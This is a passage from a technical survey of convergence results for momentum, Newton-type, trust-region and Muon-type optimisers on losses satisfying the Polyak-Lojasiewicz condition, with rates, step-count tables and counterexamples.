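Masiha and colleagues prove that, with noisy gradients of variance up to σ², PL losses can require on the order of κσ²/(με) gradient evaluations, compared with σ²/(με) for strongly convex losses. The extra factor of κ in the bound for SGD with decreasing step sizes is therefore unavoidable in the worst case.

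### Acceleration close to the minimisers

Near S, a twice continuously differentiable PL loss has the Morse-Bott property, so in the directions across S it behaves like a quadratic with curvatures between μ and L. Momentum accelerates convergence on such quadratics. Along S the gradient is almost zero, so each step's movement in those directions is about β times the previous step's. Since β is below 1, this movement shrinks to zero and the iterates converge to one minimiser.

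*Polyak's Heavy Ball Method Achieves Accelerated Local Rate of Convergence* (Kassing and Weissmann, 2024) proves that, under PL, heavy ball converges locally for any β between 0 and 1 and any η below 2(1 + β)/L, provided the loss has four continuous derivatives near the minimiser. With the best η and β, it reaches the rate that Polyak derived in 1964 for strongly convex losses. Earlier analyses under PL covered only a small range of η and β and gave no better rate than gradient descent.

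Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method*, need only two continuous derivatives of the objective. They first prove that the iterates converge linearly to a minimiser, without specifying the rate. The Hessians along the iterates therefore approach the Hessian at that minimiser, so linearising the method there gives the exact rate.

The table gives the best asymptotic rates under local PL, with step counts for κ = 10,000.

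| Method | Step size η | β | Factor per step for the distance to the limit | Steps for a tenfold reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.00/L | 0 | (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) | 5,800 |
| Nesterov | 1.33/L | 0.977 | 1 − 2/√(3κ + 1) | 99 |
| Heavy ball | 3.92/L | 0.961 | (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) | 58 |

These results are consistent with the lower bound because they apply only once a run is inside a neighbourhood of a minimiser, whose size they do not specify. The hard function satisfies their assumptions at its minimiser. Once every parameter has dropped below its notch, the function is exactly quadratic with curvatures between 1 and 5, so the local condition number is at most 5. But a parameter that no gradient has reached is still in its notch, so a run needs at least Tt gradient evaluations to enter the quadratic region. The lower bound covers only the first Tt/2 evaluations,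 on a function chosen to suit κ and ε.

The local theorems need smoothness only near the minimiser, so the jumps in the hard function's second derivative at the notches do not explain the difference.

For heavy ball, even strong convexity does not guarantee acceleration from every starting point. Kassing and Weissmann cite a result that, for every step size η and momentum β, there is a strongly convex function and a starting point for which the method either fails to converge or converges no faster than the factor (17κ − 1)/(17κ + 1) per step. At κ = 10,000, a method converging at that rate needs about 98,000 steps to reduce the loss tenfold, 17 times as many as well-tuned gradient descent.

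### An extra assumption for acceleration further away

Momentum helps away from S if the accumulated displacement keeps pointing roughly the right way. Hermant assumes a unique minimiser w* and requires, for some a between 0 and 1,

∇f(w)·(w − w*) ≥ a ||∇f(w)|| ||w − w*||.

The constant a is a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the descent direction and the direction to w*. Unlike the aiming condition for SGD, this condition does not involve the loss value.

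Let μ0 and L0 be the best constants for which f(w) − f* lies between (μ0/2)||w − w*||² and (L0/2)||w − w*||². Hermant proves that a version of Nesterov's method with randomly drawn parameters reduces the loss, with high probability, roughly like e^(−rk), where

r = a(μ0/L0)^(1/4)/√κ.

Gradient descent has a guaranteed rate of 1/κ, so momentum has the better guarantee if a exceeds (L0/μ0)^(1/4)/√κ. With κ = 10,000, this threshold is between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on L0/μ0. Even at a threshold of 0.1, the descent direction can be 84 degrees off.

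The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. A strongly convex quadratic with κ = 10,000 can have an alignment of a = 0.02, below the threshold of 0.1, yet Nesterov's method still accelerates on it. The bound combines the worst alignment with the worst PL ratio, even though they occur at different points. On the hard function, Hermant replaced the global constants with averages along the runs and found an alignment of 0.16, below the threshold of 0.19. This is consistent with the lack of acceleration, though he describes the test as heuristic.

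Poor alignment can make momentum temporarily slower than gradient descent. On the loss (1/2)(v − sin u)² + 0.0005u², started from (0, 3), the descent direction at first points partly away from the minimiser. Momentum increased the movement in that direction and took up to 1,000 steps to catch up with gradient descent. Hermant therefore also proves a version of the theorem that requires alignment only on a weighted average along the path and allows many minimisers. He cites measurements on neural networks in which the alignment was between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, the theorem gives momentum a better guarantee than gradient descent only if κ is at least a million.

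Strong quasar-convexity, which adds a quadratic term to quasar-convexity, does not guarantee acceleration, contrary to what researchers had expected. Hermant shows this using the hard function of Yue, Fang and Lin, which is also strongly quasar-convex.

### Newton-type methods

Newton's method uses the Hessian as well as the gradient and jumps to the stationary point of the local quadratic approximation. Near a minimum with a positive-definite Hessian it converges quadratically, so the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. The PL condition does not guarantee this. Rebjock and Boumal's counterexample is the valley (1/2)v²(1 + u²) from the discussion of end points. From u = √0.3333 and v = 0.01, one Newton step lands about 67 away from the line of minimisers. The step is so large because the Hessian at the starting point is nearly singular, and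 its inverse greatly magnifies the gradient's small component along the nearly flat direction.

Cubic regularisation avoids such jumps by adding the penalty (ς/3)||s||³, where s is the step, to the quadratic approximation. If the curvature in a nearly flat direction is −δ, the penalty limits the resulting step to about δ/ς. When the Hessian is Lipschitz continuous, δ is at most proportional to the distance from S, so the steps shrink as the iterates approach S. Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak proved convergence of order 4/3 under PL in 2006, and later work obtained quadratic convergence from the error bound. Since PL and the error bound are equivalent near a minimiser for such losses, quadratic convergence also holds under PL. Rebjock and Boumal extended this result to steps that only roughly minimise the penalised approximation.

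Trust-region methods limit the step differently, by minimising the quadratic approximation within a ball of radius Δ. If the Hessian has any negative eigenvalue, however small, the exact solution lies on the boundary of the ball. When S is curved, such eigenvalues occur at points arbitrarily close to it. For the loss (u² + v² − 1)², whose minimisers form the unit circle, the exact step from (0, 0.99) with Δ = 0.5 goes almost sideways to about (0.5, 1.0). The method would reject this step because the loss rises from 0.0004 to about 0.06, but one can alter the function near the landing point so that the method accepts it. An iterate can therefore start arbitrarily close to S and still leave its neighbourhood.

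Most implementations save computation by solving the problem inexactly with truncated conjugate gradients, which build the step from the gradient and repeated multiplications by the Hessian. *Fast convergence of trust-regions for non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) proves that this version stays near S and converges with order 1 + q, where q is a tolerance parameter between 0 and 1. This is a better guarantee than the exact solver has. Close to S the gradient is almost perpendicular to the flat directions, so the tiny eigenvalues barely affect the first iterations, and the stopping rule ends the computation before their effect grows.

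### Layer-wise PL

Some recent optimisers treat each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon (2024), which has been used to train large language models, sets all the singular values of the momentum matrix to approximately 1. This gives the direction of steepest descent when the size of a step is measured by its largest singular value. *Gluon* (2025) analyses a family of such methods in which every layer has its own norm.

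The matching version of PL, which Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, also uses, is

(1/2) Σᵢ ||∇ᵢf(w)||²_* ≥ μ(f(w) − f*),

where ∇ᵢf is the gradient for layer i and ||·||_* is the dual of that layer's norm. For Muon the dual norm is the sum of the singular values. That sum is at least the Euclidean length, so any PL loss is also layer-wise PL with at least the same μ. Both inequalities fail at the same stationary points, so the layer-wise one cannot hold globally for standard networks either.

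Suppose the gradient for layer i changes by at most Lᵢ times the distance that layer i moves, again in the layer's own norms. Steps of length ||∇ᵢf||_*/Lᵢ lower the loss by at least Σᵢ ||∇ᵢf||²_*/(2Lᵢ), and layer-wise PL then gives

f(w(k)) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/max Lᵢ)^k (f(w(0)) − f*).

If this smoothness bound held for all pairs of points, it would exclude neural networks. Two parameter settings that agree in layer i would have the same gradient in that layer, so no layer's gradient could depend on another layer's parameters. Even (1/2)(uv − 1)², with u and v as the layers, violates the bound. The proof needs the bound only along the segments between successive iterates, and Shulgin tested it along training runs of the small language model NanoGPT. Smoothness varied substantially between layers, and a bound of the form Lᵢ⁰ + Lᵢ¹||∇ᵢf||_*, which grows with the gradient norm, fitted better than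 a constant.

For this more general bound, *Gluon* gave only a sublinear rate under layer-wise PL. Qian and Richtárik (2026) proved a linear rate in *Convergence Analysis of Muon-type Methods with Inexact LMO in the Degenerate Case*. With exact steps, a linear rate is possible because no step can take the loss below f*, so the guaranteed decrease limits the size of the gradient and therefore the smoothness bound.

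Qian and Richtárik also allow for error in the singular values, which Muon computes only approximately. A step may be up to 1 + δ times as long as intended and achieve as little as 1 − δ times the intended descent. For constant Lᵢ, the best step size then gives ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))² times the rate of the exact method, which is one ninth of that rate when δ = 0.5. The descent requirement need not hold in layers whose gradient is already below a chosen threshold.

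That exception matters close to a minimiser. Before approximating the singular values, Muon divides the momentum matrix by its norm plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Once the momentum is much smaller than that constant, the divided matrix has singular values close to zero, and the approximation just multiplies it by a fixed number. *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (2026) uses this to prove a sharp local linear rate for Muon with momentum, which in this regime behaves like ordinary momentum gradient descent with a rescaled step size.
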